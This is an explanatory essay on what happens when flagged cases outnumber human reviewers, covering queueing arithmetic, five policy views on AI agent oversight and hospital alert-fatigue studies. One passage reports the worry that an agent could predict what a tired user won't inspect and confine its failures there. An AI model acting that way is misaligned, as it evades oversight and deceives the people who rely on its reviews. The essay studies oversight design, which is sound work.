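# Human review capacity and escalation volume in high-throughput automated systems

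## How flagged cases reach people, and the arithmetic of a full queue

In human review of automated decisions, software settles most cases itself and passes the doubtful ones to a person. A hospital's prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs may interact. A bank's monitoring software flags a payment that looks like money laundering, and an analyst decides whether to report it. Social media companies run classifiers over users' posts and send the unclear ones to moderators. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, stop before risky steps and ask their user for permission.

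Software can produce doubtful cases as fast as it produces decisions, but the staff who judge them have a fixed number of hours. Reviewer capacity is the number of cases they can judge with adequate care in a given time. Problems start when cases arrive faster than that.

### The parts of a review system

On a social network, for example, a classifier (a program trained on past examples) gives each post a score that estimates how likely it is to break the rules. A post that scores above the company's chosen threshold gets a flag, which marks it as doubtful or risky. The system then refers the post to a person, a step many authors call escalation. The post waits in a queue until a reviewer is free to rule on it. If no reviewer ever does, the default applies, and the post stays up or comes down without anyone having looked at it. A silent default is one that takes effect with no record that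 the review never happened.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's review system, where the unit of work is a "job". A classifier or a user's complaint can create a job. Two users who complain about the same post create two jobs, and a complaint about a whole page may create one for each post on it, so the queue can grow faster than the number of doubtful posts. A reviewer can clear the post, act against it, or pass it to a colleague.

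In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) describe how many platforms use two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. The paper cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer per month. Software therefore decides nearly every case alone. It also learns from a skewed sample, because people label only the posts it sends them. Mistakes on other posts go unnoticed unless someone deliberately checks for them.

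The base rate is the share of all cases that need attention, and precision is the share of flagged cases that do. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and 10 of them need attention, a base rate of 0.1 percent. The system flags 9 of those 10, but it also flags 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless cases, which adds about 100 false alarms. Reviewers get about 109 flags, 9 of them real, so precision is about 8 percent. If the company raises the threshold until the system flags only 6 real cases and 10 harmless ones, precision rises to 38 percent, but the system now misses 4 of the 10 real cases.

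A base rate of 0.1 percent is realistic. Makhijani and colleagues report that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11 percent of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. When target cases are that rare, even an accurate classifier will send reviewers mostly false alarms.

### Why waiting explodes before the queue is full

Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, needs three numbers here. Cases arrive at a rate λ (lambda). There are c reviewers, and each can clear μ (mu) cases in the same period. Utilisation, usually written ρ (rho), is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up:

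ρ = λ / (c × μ)

One might expect no waiting at all until ρ reaches 1. Waiting begins well before that, because cases come in clumps and some take longer than others. A reviewer who sits idle for ten minutes in the morning can't spend those minutes on the rush in the afternoon. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a classical formula to people who check AI output, treating the team as a single server:

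average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + V) / 2 × average handling time

V measures how uneven the handling times are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 under the exponential distribution that textbooks favour. The first factor does most of the damage. For one reviewer whose cases take five minutes on average, with V equal to 1, the formula gives these waits:

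| Utilisation | ρ / (1 − ρ) | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Large teams that share one queue have much shorter waits at the same utilisation, because a reviewer soon comes free, but the limit is still ρ = 1. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the people behind an AI system as a pool of parallel experts with one queue. It includes a fixed cost for each referral and a delay cost that rises with queue length at a constant or increasing rate.

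In an example with large teams, Makhijani and colleagues simulated having reviewers in Texas take over one more queue. The total supply of reviewer hours stayed at 1,660, while the work rose about 3 percent, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation rose from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, and the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The first factor in the formula rises about ninefold over the same range, so the simulation roughly matches the formula, even though Facebook's system breaks several textbook assumptions, partly because arrivals change through the day.

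At ρ = 1 or more, the average wait keeps growing and never settles at a fixed value, but the backlog can still be tracked. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of programmers working alongside AI agents, calculates the new backlog as the old backlog plus new arrivals minus cases resolved, with a minimum of zero. In that simulation, agents also refer more questions per finished task as defects and shortcuts accumulate in the code, so an overloaded team that lets quality slip would face more arrivals.

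### Twenty reviewers for the work of seventy

A system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and flags 0.5 percent of them produces 5,000 cases a day. At 5 minutes per case, reviewing them takes about 417 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for 6 hours a day clears 72 cases, so the system needs about 70 reviewers.

The team needs at least 70 reviewers. At that size, utilisation would be 99.2 percent and the team could handle only 40 more cases a day, so it would fall behind if the flag rate rose from 0.50 to 0.51 percent. With 78 reviewers, utilisation would be 89 percent.

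Now suppose the organisation has 20 reviewers. Utilisation is 5,000 / (20 × 72), or about 3.5. The time needed is the number of cases times the minutes per case, and the time available is the number of reviewers times the hours each one works. When the time needed exceeds the time available, at least one of four things has to change: the minutes per case, the number of cases, the number of reviewers, or the requirement that every flagged case be reviewed.

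If reviewers shorten each review to keep up, each case gets 86 seconds. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each further minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before, and that some errors survive any amount of it. If five minutes catches 95 percent of the errors a reviewer could ever catch, then on their curve 86 seconds catches about 58 percent. At some point reviewers are rubber-stamping, which means approving cases they haven't examined enough to be able to reject. In the model, a reviewer with a long line who wants to keep total delay down should wave through more of the low- and middle-risk cases and spend less time on the rest, since each minute of scrutiny holds up every case behind it. This result describes an ideal optimiser rather than actual staff, but it means that reviews can be hasty even when reviewers aren't lazy. Some of the missed errors come back later as repairs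 or complaints, which take up the same people's time.

If the organisation reduces the number of cases, the flag rate has to fall from 0.5 to 0.144 percent to yield the 1,440 cases that 20 people can handle. The organisation can raise the threshold or impose an alert cap, a fixed limit on how many cases the system may flag whatever their scores. The harm depends on how well the score ranks cases. At the earlier precision of 8 percent, 400 of the 5,000 flags are real. A perfect ranking would keep all 400 in the top 1,440, while a ranking no better than chance would drop about 285 of them.

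*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes an explicit rule for institutions that review AI-generated submissions: they should admit only as much work as reviewers can finish, so that review stays substantive. This cap limits the reviewers' load, but the queue of submissions waiting to be admitted can still grow unless the institution also regulates how much is submitted. Submitters who exceed their allowance have a separate route with an identity check, where a second queue can form if the checkers fall behind.

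The third possibility is that 3,560 flagged cases a day go unreviewed. After 20 working days, the backlog is 71,200 cases, and a new case at the back of the queue would wait 49 working days for review. For many cases, that would be too late to be useful. Lykouris and Weng give each post a limited lifetime in which people view it, after which a ruling prevents no harm. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, applies the same idea to actions. Every rule that refers an action to a person must specify how long the action stays reversible, and if the queue is too slow for an answer within that time, the system refuses the action. *SARC* argues that without such a limit, escalation is "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight.

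Raising the threshold leaves as many cases unreviewed as letting the queue overflow, 3,560 a day. An overflowing queue at least provides a list of the flagged cases that nobody opened. If the threshold is raised instead, those cases are never flagged, so there is no list of them and the statistics look healthy.

The last option is to hire about 50 people, or to get the same capacity from longer shifts if reviewers can stay attentive. This is the only one of the four options that keeps every review at full length. It is also the only one that needs budget approval, whereas hurried reviews and a growing backlog can happen without anyone deciding on them. The number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to volume, so two million decisions a day would take 139. Total headcount may not be the real constraint, since Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the shortage is usually of senior people who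 handle the hard cases.

An organisation can also combine these options. For example, hiring 30 more people would give it 50 reviewers, with 3 minutes 36 seconds for each case. Handing some of the flags to a second AI model counts as cutting the number of cases, because fewer of them reach people. At least five camps disagree about which of these options an organisation should choose.

### Questions that no later fact will settle

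In the examples so far, someone could in principle find out later whether the reviewer was right. If a bank analyst clears a payment, the account holder may call the next day to say that she never made it. If a doctor dismisses a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, blood tests and the patient's condition over the next two days will usually show whether the warning was correct. Banks and hospitals need this information to calculate precision and compare reviewers.

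A value question is about what ought to be done or preferred, and no later fact will settle it. Suppose an AI system manages a dead woman's estate and has to choose between selling the house for the best price and letting the son who lives there stay on. Later house prices will show whether the sale was profitable, but not whether it was right to move him out. Many real cases, including many in content moderation, mix questions of fact and value. Whether a post targets a particular person is largely a matter of fact, but how much cruelty a platform should tolerate is a value question. Lykouris and Weng's model assumes that a human reviewer sees a post's true harm. That is a fair simplification for fraud or spam, but for a value question there may be no such quantity to see.

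The idea of sending value questions to people comes from a worry about fixed objectives. A designer who rewards a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up may get a robot that dumps the dirt out to pick it up again. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, proposed that the machine should not start with a settled objective. They describe a game between a human and a robot, which later authors call an assistance game. Both players are rewarded according to what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it by watching and asking.

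In their toy case, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, but does not know which the human prefers. If every degree of preference is equally likely, its best choice without more information is 50 of each, which is worth 50 points whatever the human prefers. Learning the preference first would raise the expected score to about 68, so the robot has an incentive to find out even if nobody programs it to be curious.

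The human in this game always knows the answer. That is still the standard set-up. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the human knows the objective and the robot starts out not knowing it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot serve many people, whose wishes may differ widely. They note that the impossibility theorems of voting theory can then apply, and that people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. In the estate case, the son and his sister could sincerely give the robot opposite answers.

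Asking also takes up somebody's time, and a game with one human and one robot has no queue. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the problem of limited human time scalable oversight. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything, but only occasionally, because it has a "limited oversight budget". The paper's main suggestion is a learner that receives its true score on a small fraction of occasions, perhaps choosing which ones, and otherwise relies on signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt on the floor.

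Together, these two lines of work suggest a referral scheme, in which an AI system decides routine matters itself and refers a defined class of questions to people. Amodei and colleagues were mostly concerned with training, where the developer sets the pace and can stop. A referral scheme operates while the system is in use, and new cases arrive whether or not anyone is free to review them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when an agent should be overseen, and proves that under certain structural conditions an agent can keep oversight to a minimum and remain safe. Much less has been written about volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That is somewhat too strong, given the queue models of the past year, but those models assume how fast and how well people review.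 Evidence on that has to come from hospitals, banks and platforms, which have run overloaded queues for years.

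## Five views on what to do when cases outnumber reviewers

Twenty reviewers who receive 5,000 flagged cases a day can rush, drop cases, hand some to a machine or slow the whole system down. People who study and run such systems disagree about which to choose. Some of the disagreement is about cost, but much of it is about how much a human ruling is worth when each reviewer has 250 cases to decide in a day. Few authors hold only one of the five views below, and one proposal draws on three.

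### Case-by-case review fails at volume and wears down the reviewer

This argument predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described what happens to industrial plant operators when computers take over routine control. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they didn't know how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, both of which are harder than the operator's old job.

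Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that fade without use. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment, which takes time to learn. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who have to step in at once don't have that time. And because they step in only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual after lack of practice has weakened the skills they had.

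Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than he does and take more into account. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgement wasn't good enough for it, he has no sound basis even for that judgement, and Bainbridge concludes that he has "an impossible task".

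A reviewer with a full queue can still have the same problem as the operator Bainbridge describes, who has too little to do. When only 9 of 109 flags are real, the reviewer is busy all day but, like the operator, is watching for a rare event. Bainbridge does note that frequent alarms would give operators plenty of practice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, describing a process in which "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user wants the task finished but is also supposed to supervise the agent. To do that properly, she would have to follow its plan, its reasoning, the tools it picks and the instructions it gives them, all of which appear faster than she can read. Most permission prompts are routine, so she answers them by habit, and people don't easily switch from habit to careful thought in the middle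 of a task. After enough prompts, she develops approval fatigue and stops looking closely at what she approves. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep her skills fresh.

They also describe how the damage can compound. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. A tired user approves whatever reads fluently, so training on her approvals rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next careful review less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as success but no longer reflects careful checking. An agent that can predict what its user won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

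Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations can mislead, and that reading them takes attention that users no longer have.

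The paper proposes that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, that organisations plant known errors to see who catches them, and that nobody oversee output they benefit from. It also recommends breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. Much of this takes up reviewer time. If the 20 reviewers spent one of their six hours a day on unassisted practice, they could clear 1,200 cases a day instead of 1,440. An organisation that followed this advice would therefore have to hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. The paper leans towards sending fewer, by having agents finish a logical unit of work and submit it for review as a batch.

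Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes a related complaint about the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government, and he argues that people can't do what these policies ask and that the policies do harm as a result. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who checks its output. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the agency or the vendor. Heavy caseloads make this worse. In *Green*, a news item from his university (Hindi, 2025), he says that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

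Green would move the main safeguard from the review of individual cases to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If officials often need to override the algorithm, Green sees that as a reason to improve it or stop using it.

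### Refer fewer cases and choose them better

Others think human review works well enough if reviewers see the right cases. In January 2026 a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Microsoft argued in its reply that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists oversight tiered by risk among respondents' most common requests.

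OpenAI built tiers of this kind into Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should require approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified in advance.

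On this view, routine prompts use up scarce attention for almost no benefit. Worse, users come to expect that every prompt will be routine. Removing nine harmless prompts therefore leaves more time for the tenth and makes it stand out. Fatigue would then be mostly a result of poor choices about when to prompt.

A line of machine-learning research called learning to defer, to which Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation belongs, tries to make the selection precise. In a simple version, let M be the expected harm if software decides a case alone, H the expected harm if a reviewer decides it, and t the minutes that the review takes:

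gain per minute = (M − H) / t

The organisation refers the case with the highest gain first and works down the list until the reviewers' hours run out. It doesn't refer a case whose gain is zero or less. With invented figures, four actions might compare like this:

| Proposed action | Harm if wrong | Software's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Minutes | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
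| Delete a customer database | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| Pay a disputed refund | 50 | 20% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| Remove an ambiguous joke | 10 | 45% | 45% | 5 | 0 |
| Open a public web page | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The software's answer is least certain for the joke, but a reviewer would do no better, so referring it gains nothing. The refund ranks above the database because it is quick to check and a reviewer is much better at it than the software. Microsoft's rule approximates this ranking, since M rises with both impact and uncertainty, but it leaves out H, which reflects whether a person would do any better.

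A defender of selection can also argue that H falls when reviewers get fewer cases, because rested reviewers make fewer mistakes. Some recent models of reviewer fatigue include this effect. The calculation is harder to apply to value questions, because an organisation can't estimate M or H without an agreed measure of error. It can still send people the decisions that would be hardest to undo.

### Staff to the volume, or hold the system back

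On the third view, if an organisation has promised that a person will decide every flagged case and has too few reviewers, it should hire more or have its system make fewer decisions. Proponents argue that the first two views wrongly treat the number of decisions as fixed, when the organisation chose it. US bank supervisors have held a version of this view, telling banks not to tailor the volume of alerts solely to the staff they have.

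Much of the argument for making every flagged case wait for a ruling is about incentives. A company that employs too few reviewers saves on wages, while customers, patients or strangers bear most of the harm from missed cases. If the company may also raise its threshold for flagging cases, the shortage is no longer visible. When every flagged case has to wait, the shortage slows the company's own business, so its managers have a reason to fix it. With 20 reviewers and an unchanged flag rate of 0.5 percent, the system could make 288,000 decisions a day instead of a million, and managers would see that loss in their budgets.

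*Flow-by-Flow* and *SARC* apply the same principle by limiting the work that enters review and refusing actions that can't get an answer in time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a legal architecture for AI agents. The person responsible for an agent sets out its permissions in clauses that software can apply. A gate outside the agent checks each proposed act against those clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person, and the agent can't suppress or bypass an escalation. If the person approves, the gate carries out exactly the act she saw.

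The permissions also set a rate of escalation. If an agent refers a large number of cases, either its permissions narrow or a second person has to approve. A second approver roughly doubles the human time each case needs, so clearing the queue is probably not the aim. The agent waits, and the delay affects whoever wanted its work done. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing permissions can also cause harm, because an agent that suddenly can't perform may put its owner in breach of contract. They therefore want the clauses to limit how far the permissions can narrow.

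Blycha and colleagues' system records every approval against a named person, which they count as a safeguard because even reflexive approvals can be traced. Green's argument suggests that the record mainly makes it easier to blame an overworked employee. Blycha and colleagues concede that their architecture does not address the quality of the thought behind an approval.

Holding the system back is easiest where stopping is safe. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. She wrote that the process "should not be built" if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A hospital is more like the aircraft, because a patient may get worse while a warning awaits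 review.

It also matters who controls the source of the cases. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine several failures, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. They distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent from shared or open environments, where no organisation can control the whole. A company can slow down its own agents, but if another company's agents are filling its queue, it can only refuse to deal with them.

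### Give routine review to a model

One view is that a second AI system should do the routine checking, since it doesn't tire as people do. Anthropic now offers this for its coding agent, Claude Code, where a model decides on routine actions that would otherwise have produced a prompt. People write the policy that the model applies and decide the most serious cases themselves.

Supporters can borrow two of their premises from Bainbridge. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare abnormalities because people can't. She also thought that people can't check fast, fully specified decisions in real time and can only judge them at a more general level. This view gives people roughly the work she thought they could do, which is setting standards and judging whether the overall pattern is acceptable. Blycha and colleagues, who would also use models as checkers, compare this arrangement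 to an investor who sets buying and selling prices in advance. It is fair to attribute a trade made on those terms to her, even though she wasn't watching when it happened.

Letting a model close most flags could save reviewers a lot of time. The 20 reviewers can clear 1,440 of the 5,000 daily flags, which leaves them no spare time to check other decisions. If a model closed 4,000 flags and sent them the other 1,000, they could also check 240 of the model's decisions, a 6 percent sample, and still be busy only 86 percent of the time.

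The checking model may miss what the first system missed. If an agent takes a harmful action in 1 case out of 100 and an independent checker misses 1 in 10 of those actions, 1 harmful case in 1,000 gets through. A checker that shares the agent's blind spots may add almost nothing. Blycha and colleagues cite research which found that language models recognise their own outputs and score them more favourably than those of other models. They suggest using a different model for the check. They would also let a learned checker restrict an agent or send a case to a person, but never widen the agent's authority. Under that rule, a checker can't authorise an act that the clauses forbid, though it may still fail to stop a harmful one. The rule doesn't relieve people of approval prompts, because approvals stay with them until someone changes the clauses.

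Some people would go further and argue that well-aligned AI will eventually make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could reward the wrong behaviour. They accept automated checks for properties that need no judgement, and suggest "guardian agents" that watch for signs that a reviewer is tiring. They think a model should help the person who decides, whereas on this view the model makes most of the decisions.

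### Questions become rarer as answers accumulate

The last view is that escalations fall as reviewers answer more of them. A new system escalates many cases because it has received little guidance, and each answer can settle a whole class of similar cases. The high early volume is therefore part of setting the system up and shouldn't determine the permanent number of reviewers. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot doesn't need to ask again once it has learned whether the human prefers paperclips or staples. Theorems on learners that can ask for help give the view some formal support, under assumptions about how far one answer carries over to similar cases.

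Blycha and colleagues propose recording each escalation and its ruling, and having a learning component analyze the record. If the responsible person consistently approves one kind of act, the component can propose a change to the clauses. Once she approves the change, the gate lets such acts through without escalating them to her. Blycha and colleagues expect the cost of monitoring to fall over time, other things being equal.

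How long the overload lasts depends on how many future cases each ruling settles. If each day's rulings permanently cut the daily flow of flagged cases by 2 percent, it would take about 62 working days for the flow to fall from 5,000 to the 1,440 that the team can handle. By then the backlog would be around 89,000 cases, and clearing it would take until about day 168, or somewhat sooner if new rulings also settled cases already waiting. An organisation that believed this forecast might hire only temporary staff, for eight months.

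If the business is also growing by 2 percent a day, the two effects almost cancel out and the queue never recovers. Growth that fast is rare in an established company but not in the first weeks of a popular product, when the system has the fewest past rulings to draw on. Past rulings also help less with new kinds of case, such as those that arise when the agent gets a new tool or starts operating in a country with different laws.

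Approval fatigue can also distort what the system learns, because reviewers are most likely to approve cases without reading them during an overload, and the system learns from those approvals. A learning component cannot distinguish a kind of act that a tired reviewer always approves without reading from one that a careful reviewer always approves. Requiring a person to confirm each new rule offers some protection, provided that she reads the rule more carefully than she read the cases.

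### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that somebody could find out, such as whether reviewers catch a smaller share of real problems as cases multiply, and why. A decline is consistent with all five views, so its cause matters more. If it disappears when reviewers get enough time per case, that favours hiring. If it disappears when most flags are real, that favours better selection of cases. If attention fades even among reviewers with ample time and good flags, Mitchell and colleagues are right that the work itself causes the decline, and handing routine review to a model also looks more attractive.

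Microsoft's approach relies on someone setting the threshold for human review by risk. If organisations do that and then hire enough reviewers to match, outsiders have little reason to interfere. But if they raise the threshold whenever they are short of staff, selecting cases this way hides the shortage, and the case for outside rules on staffing or volume is much stronger.

The choice between these views depends partly on what happens to the cases nobody reviews. If an organisation holds them, records them and eventually rules on them, it has shown that holding back is practical. If they go through automatically and without notice, the choice depends on what they contained. Mostly harmless cases would suggest that the system was flagging too much, which favours selection. Serious cases would favour more staff or a smaller system, and would support Green's criticism that human oversight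 gives false comfort.

An organisation can use below-threshold testing, where people review a sample of cases just under the cut-off, to find out whether selection will keep the load within capacity. If reviewers find almost no real cases, the cut-off is working. If they keep finding real cases and the team is already at capacity, better selection won't be enough, and the organisation needs more people, fewer decisions or a model that can do some of the work.

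A fair test of whether a model can replace a human reviewer compares it with the organisation's actual reviewers, working late in the day and behind schedule. The model would justify the handover if it caught more than they do and missed different cases from the system it checks. If both systems miss the same cases, the handover saves time without adding much safety, and people have to keep more of the work. On value questions, a test can only show how often the model and the reviewer agree, and perhaps whether the reviewer would keep her answer after reading the model's reasons.

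Finally, an organisation can treat overload as temporary if the number of referrals falls and stays down, and few of the earlier answers are later reversed. The number matters more than the rate per thousand decisions, because the rate can fall while reviewers receive more referrals. If the number stays level or grows, waiting won't help, and the organisation has to choose among the other four courses.

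## Do people attend less as alerts multiply? Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have some of the best data on how reviewers respond to a growing load, because their software logs each alert and what the doctor or nurse did next.

### How prescribing software raises an alert

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of rules. It may warn that the dose is too high, that the drug interacts with another the patient takes, or that the patient is allergic to it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) explains that basic systems only compare the new drug with the patient's list of allergies, while more complex ones also check whether the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

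Near matches also trigger allergy alerts. An order for levofloxacin will trigger one if the patient has a recorded allergy to ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic from the same group. A penicillin allergy can trigger an alert for cephalexin, which belongs to a different but related group.

A doctor overrides an alert when she dismisses it and proceeds with the order. In many hospitals, the alert opens a box that halts the order until she either cancels the order or overrides the warning, usually by giving a reason. Other hospitals show the warning as a line of text under the order, and researchers count an override whenever she completes the order unchanged. Either way, the log records what she did but not whether she read the warning, so the override rate is only an indirect measure of attention.

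### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers use "alert fatigue" to mean either overload or desensitisation, and Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test these two explanations against each other in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Overloaded clinicians get more information than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss the useful part. Desensitisation happens when an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Removing useless alerts and lightening the work should help with overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look should help with desensitisation.

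The data came from 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York City, between January 2010 and June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but less than 1 percent of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly go lower, so the clearest results are for reminders.

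A clinician's likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 40 percent). Repeats had a separate effect, with acceptance 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in their share of a clinician's reminders. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26 percent of the typical clinician's reminders and 32 percent of their drug alerts.

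These are relative changes, so a 30 percent drop takes an acceptance rate of 20 percent down to 14. That is still enough for additional reminders to reduce the total number a clinician acts on. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them acts on 0.60. With four reminders and a rate of 14 percent, she acts on 0.56, and with five, after another 30 percent drop, she acts on 0.49. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 reminders per visit.

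This calculation assumes that the additional reminders cause the drop. The study can't prove that, because it compares clinicians with one another, and those who get more reminders may also get worse ones. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects something they didn't measure, such as how many drugs patients take.

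The researchers found no effect of workload, measured as the number of patients or visits per year. Time pressure may still matter, because these annual counts mostly reflect whether a clinician works full-time or part-time. A part-timer with six minutes per patient is under more pressure than a full-timer with twenty, but the researchers had no data on minutes per patient. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether hiring more staff would help.

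The test of desensitisation was also limited. It covered 46 clinicians and only six new reminders, the ones that had run long enough to follow. If people get used to alerts, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. That happened with just one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because later in the season more patients had already had their shot elsewhere. But the health centres had used the same records system since 2003, so many of these clinicians may have stopped paying attention to new reminders before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

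### Override rates over the years

Studies that follow a hospital for longer do find that overrides rise. Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, examined 611,192 drug-allergy alerts from two large academic hospitals in Boston. Prescribers overrode 83.3 percent of the alerts in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013. Légat and colleagues report a steeper rise in a smaller sample, from 69 percent of allergy alerts in 2001 (72 of 105) to 81 percent in 2006 (341 of 420).

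In Boston, the growing share of allergy alerts that were for opioids explains only a small part of the rise in the override rate. This shift could raise the rate without any change in attention, because prescribers overrode 89 percent of opioid alerts and about 83 percent of the others. But even a 15-point increase in the opioid share would raise the overall rate by less than one point, and the actual rise was 4.3 points.

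A study in Seoul makes staff turnover an unlikely explanation too. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at one large hospital for 18 months after it introduced a new records system, which showed alerts as text under the order without interrupting the doctor. Doctors overrode 61.9 percent of 2.7 million alerts. The trend turned upwards at month 12, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Newcomers could not have driven this rise, because the study included only doctors who wrote orders in every month.

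This looks like desensitisation, but alerts also became more frequent after the first year, and the doctors who received the most alerts had the largest increases. Overload would produce the same pattern. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, looked more closely at the emergency department of the same hospital over the same months. Doctors there overrode 63.8 percent of 102,887 alerts. The two studies overlap, so their similar override rates don't confirm each other. The emergency doctors were evidently not dismissing every alert by reflex, because the rate varied with the patient's condition. They overrode 57 percent of alerts for the most severely ill patients, 69 percent for the least severely ill, and 86 percent for patients with cuts.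 Residents overrode 64 percent and senior faculty 56 percent, which doesn't fit the common belief that experienced doctors ignore alerts because they already know the information in them.

### Whether an override is an error

Many clinicians would say that a high override rate only shows how bad the alerts are. Allergy alerts often rely on poor records. People record nausea, a common side effect, as an allergy, and according to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, 30 to 50 percent of allergy entries lack the details needed to judge the risk. Severe reactions are also rare. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* reports that one institution had 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs, or about 1 in 5,400. The rate must be higher among patients with a true allergy,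 but many people with an allergy on file don't have one.

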